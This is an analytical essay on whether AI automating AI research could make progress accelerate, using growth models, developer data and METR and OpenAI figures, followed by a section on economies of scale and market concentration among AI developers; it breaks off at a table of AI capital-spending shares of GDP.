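*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) measures how much research it takes to sustain growth. In its best-known example, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years for more than four decades, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper counts researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of a skilled worker. In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, yet productivity growth was no faster at the end of that period.

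Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. For the whole economy, the paper's estimates imply an r of about 0.32. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but extra research produced far more progress in chips. Part of the gap comes from the units, since a chip with twice as many transistors is not worth twice as much to most users. But the amount of computing a chip provides matters directly to anyone who wants to run AI researchers.

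### Replacing births with chips

Since higher output stopped leading to larger families, rich countries have kept research growing largely by moving a bigger share of their workers into it. That share cannot rise indefinitely. American research effort grew by about 4.3% a year over the period Bloom and his co-authors studied. With r at 0.32, that implies productivity growth of 1.4% a year. If effort had grown only as fast as the American population did in the 2010s, productivity growth would eventually have fallen to about 0.2% a year.

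With AI researchers, better technology could again lead to more research labour. Their number depends on the computing power available, C, and on how efficiently software uses it. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on it. Then L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes

yearly improvement in A = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If A doubles and the number of chips stays the same, research output, meaning the yearly improvement in A, changes by a factor of 2^(1+λ−β). Growth accelerates only if research output more than doubles, because the software is already twice as good and the improvement has to be a larger percentage of it. This requires λ to be larger than β, which means r must be above one.

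The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. In both, λ is one and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | r = 2 (β = 0.5) | r = 0.5 (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Research output after A doubles | 2.8 times as high | Unchanged |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 96 months |
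| Time for all later doublings to finish | 41 months from the start | Never |

In the right-hand case, software is still 11 times as efficient after ten years. Growth accelerates in the left-hand case only because AI supplies the researchers. With a fixed human staff, doubling A would raise research output by a factor of just 1.4, and growth would slow.

Erdil and Besiroglu's condition was easier to meet because it allowed for spending output on more chips, whereas here all the acceleration must come from better software. The stricter condition matters for AI strategy because a loop that met it could speed up within months, before anyone had built many more data centres.

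### Why each round takes time

The 41-month figure in the table is based on the assumption that improvement is continuous. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a system before it can work on its successor. Ord proves that efficiency can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time each of these cycles takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every cycle takes at least three months, efficiency cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, however large the finite improvement per cycle.

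This makes less practical difference than it might seem. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a long time. Ord thinks it plausible that the loop would speed up until each trip around it took some minimum time, then continue at a very fast but steady rate before levelling off. If each trip took three months and doubled efficiency, software would become 16 times as efficient every year, compared with three times in one common estimate of the recent pace.

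Ord also shows that nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether growth will explode. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, the curve might eventually become vertical, or it might keep rising without ever doing so. He suggests that governments require leading developers to report how long their loops take.

### Research that feeds across sectors

AI researchers can improve chips as well as software, and better chips allow more AI researchers to run. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) analyses such feedback loops, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the first paper's method. For every pair of inputs, economists record how much faster the first improves when there is 1% more of the second, and they arrange these numbers in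 a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above one.

For software and chips alone, this comes down to

f × (r for software + r for chips) > 1

where f is the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more AI labour. (If developers choose the cheapest mix of inputs, f equals AI's share of research spending.) Two fields with an r of 0.6 would each stall if AI improved only that field. If AI did all the research in both, the sum would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate.

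With r at 5 for chips and 1 for software, an AI share of only 17% would be enough. But that calculation ignores how long each step takes, a serious omission for chips because a new design can't help AI research until a factory has made it in large numbers. Ord also expects that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. The chip loop therefore looks strong but slow, and the software loop may be too weak even though it is fast.

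Davidson and his co-authors also let output pay for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this feedback already happens inside AI companies, whose revenue and fundraising grow as their models improve. The feedback can be strong within a company long before AI has much effect on GDP, because the company only has to attract money that already exists.

### Can AI researchers manage without more experiments?

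More AI researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily research labour can replace research compute. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, the software loop accelerates whenever r is above one. If the elasticity is below one, compute limits research no matter how many AI researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of human researchers would already have been enough for growth to accelerate.

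The elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers was estimated from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the simpler version of the model, these changes imply an elasticity of 2.58, which means computing and researchers can easily replace each other.

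The other version counts experiments rather than raw compute. Whitfill and Wu reason that researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the leading ones, which grew so fast that the cost of each experiment rose faster than pay. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

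Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance and puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the estimate of −0.10 depends only on how the number of employees changed with prices. Companies bought more compute largely because bigger models worked better, and in the first estimate this looks like substitution even if the compute didn't replace researchers.

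The disagreement is about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If AI researchers became much better than people at predicting large results from small tests, the same chips would support many more useful experiments. One reason for doubt is a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. It found that methods for the main stage of training had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale, which suggests that some improvements show their value only in large models.

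OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute, so respondents valued a given percentage of compute more highly than the same percentage of headcount. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were exactly one, those answers would imply that compute has about 60% of the weight in research, and r would have to exceed 2.4 rather than one. Hypothetical answers are poor evidence for a precise figure, but they suggest that AI would have to overcome a real shortage of compute.

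### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the software loop today, when people still do much of the research. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is one, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points also double research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

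Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that they helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the loop was below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only one input to research.

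The 15% is no more certain, because it assumes that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The table still assumes that effort triples every year, but replaces the assumption about software efficiency with other published estimates of software progress.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (main training stage, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
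| 2.5-fold (main training stage, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their assumption) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole development process) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole development process) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the last estimate is right, the loop is already above the threshold. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

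A loop can speed up progress a good deal without sustaining itself. If each gain produces another half as large, an initial gain of 1 leads to another 0.5, then 0.25, and the total approaches 2. In general, a loop of strength q makes progress 1/(1−q) times as fast. At 9% against a threshold of 15%, q is 9/15, or 0.6, and the eventual pace is 2.5 times what it would be without the loop.

Evidence published since fits this fairly well. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It put the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80% of it to AI, according to Infobae's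 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A loop with q at 0.47 would account for the full 1.9-fold speed-up.

The most sceptical recent estimate comes from the technology writer Ramez Naam, who argued in October 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself (*Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*). This puts q between 0.1 and 0.2, enough for a speed-up of at most 1.25 times. That is hard to reconcile with METR's range, since only the bottom of it comes close.

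METR's result also has weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Even so, few forecasters a year earlier expected much acceleration. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple in speed by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%.

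The loop also seems to be getting stronger, and small increases in q matter more as q rises. When q is 0.8, progress is five times as fast as it would be without the loop, and when q is 0.9, it is ten times as fast. The loop could not sustain itself at either value, but governments would still have little time to respond.

An acceleration might not last, or might not spread beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI model whose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing. If AI improves only one of them, even unlimited progress on that step can at most double overall efficiency. They expect AI to do best at problems with quick, clear tests, such as making code run faster. AI research could then speed up with little effect on most of the economy.

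### What OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, has the most detailed figures on how much research AI does by itself. It estimates that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

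These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI warns that this choice may have changed as the models improved. The rates also give a routine check the same weight as an important discovery. Researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models, though some who worked on the main stage of training had developed ideas together with an agent.

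Human help is another complication. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same title, found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, so the results also depend on its accuracy.

Most importantly, the success rates do not measure how much faster AI improves. Agents' working time per researcher rose 11-fold by October. Over roughly the past year, OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the capabilities index. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures use different versions of the index and cover different periods, but they are not evidence that progress sped up in proportion to agents' working time. OpenAI says that compute limits progress and may limit it more as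 other obstacles disappear.

Agents do worse when nobody has defined the task for them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor's team gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them on poor data, and they finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two cases are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. But success rates on short tasks would not reveal this tendency to drop good ideas too early.

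### Experiments that would measure the loop

AI companies could settle much of this with data they already have. To estimate r, economists need to know how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given level of ability, at both small and large scale. They also need to know how fast spending on researchers, experiments and AI labour has grown, adjusted for prices. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what developers spend running AI for their own research.

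Measuring the effect of better models on research requires an experiment. A developer could randomly assign a new model to half its research teams and a model that scores 4.5 points lower to the rest, give every team the same compute, and compare how much training compute each group's discoveries saved. If r is one and the discoveries made with the new model saved twice as much, the loop would be at the threshold. If they saved 20% more, q would be about a quarter.

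Answering Whitfill and Wu's question would take a similar trial in which some teams get twice as much AI labour, some get twice as much compute, and some get both. If more AI labour achieved little without more compute, the software loop would soon stall with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simpler version: asking research managers how much more progress they would make in each case. Developers would have to repeat these measurements with every major model, because a loop that is too weak this year could pass the threshold with the next model.

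## Do economies of scale favour a few AI developers?

If AI speeds up AI research, the developers of the best models will benefit first. The number of such developers depends partly on whether a large developer can serve each customer more cheaply than a small one.

Economists asked the same question about software. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian pointed out in the late 1990s that digital goods cost almost nothing to copy, so nearly all the cost is fixed and the largest seller has a big advantage. Some digital goods also have network effects, meaning they become more useful as more people use them. For example, office workers choose the word processor their colleagues have because they need to exchange files. W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that when competing technologies gain from each new user, a small early lead can decide which one takes the whole market, even if a rival is better.

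Network effects have been weak for AI models so far. A person who drafts a contract with Claude can send it to a lawyer who uses ChatGPT. The case that a few developers will dominate therefore relies mainly on costs.

### Average cost with one developer and with many

A developer's average cost per customer is

F/q + c

where F is the fixed cost of creating the model, q is the number of customers and c is the cost of serving one of them. Suppose that a model costs $10 billion to create, that serving a customer for a year takes $100 of computing, and that 500 million people want the service for that year. The table gives the average cost if equally good developers split the market evenly, next to the figure for software that costs just as much to create but nothing to copy.

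| Developers | Customers each | Average cost, AI | Average cost, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 million | $120 | $20 |
| 2 | 250 million | $140 | $40 |
| 5 | 100 million | $200 | $100 |
| 10 | 50 million | $300 | $200 |
| 25 | 20 million | $600 | $500 |

A single developer always has the lowest cost, because each additional one has to spend another $10 billion on its own model. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Computing costs make AI a much weaker natural monopoly than software. With five developers instead of one, average cost rises by two thirds for AI and fivefold for software. Customers could easily be better off with five, since a monopolist could charge far more than $200.

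The last row reasonably represents a national developer that sells only at home. With 20 million customers, its average cost is five times that of a company serving all 500 million.

These figures assume that each model earns money for a full year. If better models replaced it after four months, the developer would have a third as long to recover the $10 billion, and the average cost with five developers would rise from $200 to $400 a year. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that OpenAI earned $6 billion in those four months and spent $4 billion on the computing to run its products. That left about $2 billion, much less than the $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. Some of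 that research will have helped with later models, so the comparison makes GPT-5 look like a worse investment than it was.

### Serving costs and research costs

According to Sevilla and colleagues, software companies typically keep 60% to 80% of their revenue after paying the direct costs of providing their product. OpenAI kept about 30% in the GPT-5 period, partly because free users accounted for 40% to 50% of the computing it used to run models.

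Anthropic disclosed a much higher figure in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that it had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. It therefore kept about 85 cents of each dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and partners' fees, it kept 66 cents. Including the cost of serving free users, which was at most $640 million, would lower the 85 cents to about 81.

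AI already looks like ordinary software by this measure, but probably partly because computing power was scarce. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so it had little idle capacity and little need to compete on price.

Training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66% of Anthropic's compute bill in those six months, and serving customers accounted for at most 27%. The table compares this split with Epoch AI's figures for earlier periods and for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

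| Company and period | Revenue | Research and training compute | Cost of serving customers | Research compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.36 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.91 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | $2.70 |
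| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | $6.80 |

Research compute is close to a fixed cost, because a developer needs roughly the same experiments whether it has a thousand customers or a million. A rival with Anthropic's research programme and prices but a quarter of its sales would have spent $1.46 on research compute for every dollar it earned in the first half of 2026, so it would have lost money even before paying any salaries. MiniMax and Z.ai were in a worse position, even though each spent less than a tenth as much on research compute as Anthropic.

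Growing faster than planned can also temporarily raise a developer's cost of serving each extra customer. Anthropic's revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute spending that quarter at nearly $10 billion, so about half of it was at the higher price.

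Long contracts carry the opposite risk. By 10 November Anthropic had made $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. If demand fell short, serving one more customer would cost Anthropic almost nothing, and it could cut prices sharply to fill the data centres, as airlines do with empty seats. Smaller rivals would then have to match prices too low to cover any developer's research costs.

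### Train once, deploy many

The average-cost formula treats c as given, but a developer can lower it by spending more on training. It can train a small model on much more data than usual, which raises the upfront cost but makes every answer cheaper, or train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation). It can also spend less on training and more on each answer, by having the model reason for longer or try each problem several times.

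Epoch AI derives increasing returns to scale from this trade. Let T be the compute that trains a model and I the compute that runs it. For a given model, twice as much I runs twice as many copies and doubles output. Suppose also that a developer can divide T by any number x and keep output the same by multiplying I by x^k. These two assumptions are enough to show that

output is proportional to I × T^k

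Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that k is around one, though with a lot of uncertainty. If k is one, doubling I doubles output, and doubling T doubles it again. A developer with twice the compute produces four times as much, at half the cost per unit. If k is one half, output rises 2.8-fold and the cost per unit falls by 29%.

All copies of a model share one training run, so a developer can afford to spend far more on that run than anyone could spend educating one person.

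If this continued without limit, it would strongly favour monopoly, because a developer with ten times the computing of its rival would have a tenth of its unit cost. Epoch AI gives two reasons why it can't. First, developers have found that they can trade one kind of compute for the other only over a range of a few factors of ten. This limit is the less serious one, since increasing returns survive if T and I grow together. Second, every task takes some minimum amount of computing, and beyond some point more training stops improving performance on it. A model that already answers a shop's delivery questions correctly has little to gain from a larger training run. Increasing returns therefore last for a limited number of doublings, and that number will be larger for designing chips than for answering customers' emails.

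How developers divide their computing is only weak evidence about k. In the formula, a developer with a fixed total gets the most output when training compute (T) is k times the compute used to run models (I). OpenAI spent about $2.4 billion on running its models in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that it spent $500 million on final training runs and $5 billion on all research and development compute. Counting only the final runs makes k about 0.2, and counting all the research makes it about 2. The formula was not designed for research spending, and k could lie anywhere between these values.

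Epoch AI also applies the formula to an imaginary economy in which AI systems make chips. Doubling the stock of chips doubles the amount of training, which doubles the growth rate when k is one. Output then accelerates even without new ideas, so the argument supplements the one by Erdil and Besiroglu. The model assumes that chips never wear out and that extra training always helps, so it describes at most a temporary phase.

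### How much better is the more expensive model?

Scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more training, seem to suggest that economies of scale do not favour a few developers. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls by only about 11% when training compute rises tenfold. Martens (2024) points out in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* that developers also have to increase the model's size and its training data to get even that reduction. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error only 12% higher.

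CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, extrapolated that a billion-dollar version of a model would pass about 80% of a set of test problems and a trillion-dollar version only 90%. People then beat both figures by finding better ways to use existing models. That is encouraging for small developers with good ideas, although the largest developer can use the same ideas.

Test scores can show diminishing returns while output shows Epoch AI's increasing returns, because customers pay for finished work. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes it 90% of the time. Few customers would notice that difference in accuracy on a one-step job.

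How much a developer gains from having a slightly better model depends on what customers use it for. Customers may pay several times as much for the best model for long, difficult work such as building software. For routine work, they have good reason to buy the cheapest model that is good enough. A few developers selling expensive models could then share the market for hard problems, while many developers selling cheap models compete for everything else.

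### How a leader could pull away

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra see a tendency towards concentration among AI developers. The first reason is that fixed costs keep rising. Martens reports that the cost of training a leading model rose from about $1,000 in 2017 to nearly $200 million in 2024. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's has tripled each year.

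Growth in the AI market may not make room for more companies, as it normally would. The economist John Sutton argued in 1991 that when companies attract customers by spending on research or advertising, a larger market leads the biggest ones to spend more. The fixed cost of competing then rises along with sales, so small rivals are no closer to being able to afford it.

Korinek and Vipra's second reason is data from users. People who use a model show its developer where it fails, and the developer can train the next model on those cases. Google's search engine improved in a similar way. The effect is probably weaker for AI, because many business contracts bar developers from training on customers' data, and developers can generate their own practice problems for subjects such as mathematics and programming.

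AI that speeds up its owner's research could matter more than either. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. According to Rijo, Anthropic also told investors that it may soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

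Faster research through AI widens the leader's lead only to the extent that rivals speed up less. Suppose AI makes the leader's progress 1.9 times as fast, the figure METR reported for Anthropic. If a follower with slightly older models progresses 1.6 times as fast, the gap widens each year by 3.6 months of progress at the old pace. If the follower got no help from AI, the gap would widen by nearly 11 months a year. The smaller figure is more realistic while developers sell access to models close to their best, because followers can use those models too. A developer that kept its best model for its own researchers would gain a larger lead but give up revenue it needs for computing.

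Control of computing could also determine which developers can keep competing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and, together with Microsoft, sell it computing, resell Claude and compete with it. SpaceXAI, which develops its own models, has agreed to rent Anthropic capacity worth up to $120.5 billion, but either company can end that deal on 90 days' notice after early 2027. So far these suppliers have evidently valued the rent, or their shares in Anthropic, above the chance to weaken a competitor. A supplier might choose differently if it thought it was close to a decisive lead.

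### Copying, open models and customers who leave

A company that trails the leader can skip many of the leader's experiments, because it can learn what works from publications, rumours or the models themselves.

If followers save money this way, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research and development compute than the roughly 10% at OpenAI. Denain and Wu find a share of 23% at MiniMax, which fits, but Z.ai's share is only 12%, close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share would also drop to about 12% without its video models. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't show how much followers save.

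There is more direct evidence that followers copy the leader. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Even at a dollar each, these would have cost about $13 million, or roughly 0.3% of what Anthropic spent on research and training compute in 2025. Distillation on this scale lets a follower avoid much of the fixed cost that is supposed to protect the leader. But it only works once the leader has a model to copy, so it helps followers stay close behind rather than overtake.

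Some followers then give away open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. In August 2026, four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), a bulletin from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, and European companies including Siemens were trying out Chinese models in their own systems. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI expected any new ability at the frontier to become widely available in less than a year. It concluded that a company would have to keep improving its models or offer better services around them to keep its advantage.

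American limits on chip sales have not prevented this. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, said in 2026 that it had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made processors (Fortune, 2026).

Falling prices are ambiguous evidence about whether scale favours a few developers. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, without lowering its profit margins. Customers gain from this, but cheaper serving does not help small developers catch up. If c fell from $100 to $20 in the earlier example, average cost would be $40 with one developer and $120 with five, so splitting the market would triple the cost instead of raising it by two thirds. Serving is already getting cheaper to some degree. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity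 grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity can run more agents. Followers gain from a different trend, the falling cost of developing a model of a given standard.

Customers can usually leave. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and five of them provide about a quarter of its revenue, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. This shows how fast their use of AI grew, but it is weak evidence of loyalty, because they may have increased their spending on rival models just as much. Use of Anthropic's own applications is a better sign of attachment, because retraining staff on a different application is harder than sending questions to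 a different model. More than half of its large customers now use these applications as well as buying direct access to its models, up from around 30% at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but grew by only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and partly to a strong rival from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer. Anthropic was also short of computing power throughout. The slowdown is consistent with customers responding to quality within a few months, but it does not prove that they did.

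### Market shares in 2026

The market looks highly concentrated by revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI was earning at a rate of over $40 billion a year in August 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, including the share its resellers keep, which Anthropic counts as a marketing cost. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as these two, so OpenAI and Anthropic take roughly 91% of the revenue of all eight. Including Google would reduce that share considerably, but its AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business.

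Usage can look completely different on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among many companies' models through one interface. At one point in mid-July 2026, the five most popular models there were all Chinese, as were six of the top ten. OpenRouter's users can switch models with very little effort, and many of them care a lot about price. Large businesses more often buy directly from an AI developer, so OpenRouter doesn't represent the whole market well, though it is a good guide to what happens when switching is easy.

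Epoch AI counted five companies at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. OpenAI may have been narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. Within a year, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI, and its Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Developers needed an enormous amount of computing power to compete at this level, but having the most did not put a developer first.

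### How many developers the market can pay for

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how many large developers the market can support. Its compute spending reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter. If two thirds of that still went on research, research compute cost about $26 billion a year. A developer that keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving and marketing costs needs about $40 billion in annual revenue to pay for that. Anthropic and OpenAI have combined revenue of about $108 billion a year, enough to support two or three developers that spend this much on research compute.

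The number of developers the market can support depends on whether revenue or research spending grows faster, and for a time revenue did. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its research compute rose about fivefold. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, while its research and development spending, according to TechSpot, rose from $7.8 billion to $19.2 billion. The market could therefore pay for more developers than a year earlier. That trend may not last. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its commitments in the year to September 2027, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that its yearly revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup all its commitments. If research spending quadrupled in a year when revenue only doubled, the market could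 support half as many developers.

Some companies can stay at the frontier without earning back what they spend on it. Google and Meta have large profits from advertising, and investors have been willing to cover losses at the others. Developers can also avoid competing for the same customers. As Sevilla and colleagues observe, Anthropic has concentrated on programming while Meta wants to provide AI companions, and a market with a few sellers can be very profitable for all of them. It seems most likely that two to five companies will be at the frontier over the next few years. A single winner would require a research speed-up that rivals could not share, or a collapse in investment that only one developer survived.

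The prospects for countries are narrower. The five developers with the most computing power in late 2025 are all American. Some Chinese companies follow closely on small budgets, and China's government could pay the fixed cost if it decided a frontier model was worth having at a loss. If a medium-sized country's developer sold mostly at home, it would be near the bottom of the average-cost table. The country could still run an open-weight model in its own data centres, paying c but not F, but it would be some months behind.

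This matters for anyone who hopes to make AI safer through agreements among the leading developers. A handful of companies could delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability by agreeing not to build it. But once one of them released it, other companies could probably reproduce it within a year, and rules that bound only the leaders would then no longer be enough.

### What happens when the lead changes

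The best evidence on market structure would come from the months after one developer overtakes another. Marketplaces and large business customers know how much is spent on each model, for which kinds of work, and when customers switch. If a developer that fell three months behind kept nearly all its revenue from difficult work, customers would be more attached to their suppliers than their contracts suggest, and an early leader could gain a lasting advantage. If it lost half of that revenue within a quarter, any company that could pay for the research could still take the lead.

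Attempts to stop distillation should also show how much followers depend on copying. If the leading developers blocked it and open-weight models fell from several months behind to two years behind, that would suggest copying had been the main thing keeping the market competitive, and concentration would probably increase. If the gap hardly changed, that would suggest followers were developing most of their models' capabilities themselves.

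Developers could measure k from their own records by taking several models that differ in training compute but use the same methods, giving them the same jobs, and comparing how much compute each uses per finished job. If ten times the training compute reduced compute per job tenfold on long jobs, k would be close to one, and the largest developer would have a cost advantage that small ones could not match by cutting their prices. If compute per job fell by only a fifth, k would be about 0.1. The main advantage of size would then be spreading research costs over more customers, which matters less as the market grows, unless the leaders keep spending more on research.

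## What is spent on AI computing now, and how it compares with past booms

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, so the cost of building it falls first on the hyperscalers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from the about $640 billion they expected in January.

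US GDP is about $32 trillion, so these four companies are spending the equivalent of about 2.3% of it. Other published shares for 2026 range from 0.8% to 2.4%, and the figure is close to 5% if spending is defined broadly enough.

### Why the shares differ

The lowest figure, from Juniewicz's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026), covers AI-related construction and equipment inside the United States. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) counts AI investment by a wider range of companies. Wachter and Wachter and the economics newsletter The Overshoot count all spending by the five hyperscalers worldwide. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) measures all American investment in information technology, including software. The consultancy Gartner gives the broadest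 total, reported in Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*.

| Source | Spending counted | Divided by | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | AI-related data-centre construction, computers and networking in the US | US GDP | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
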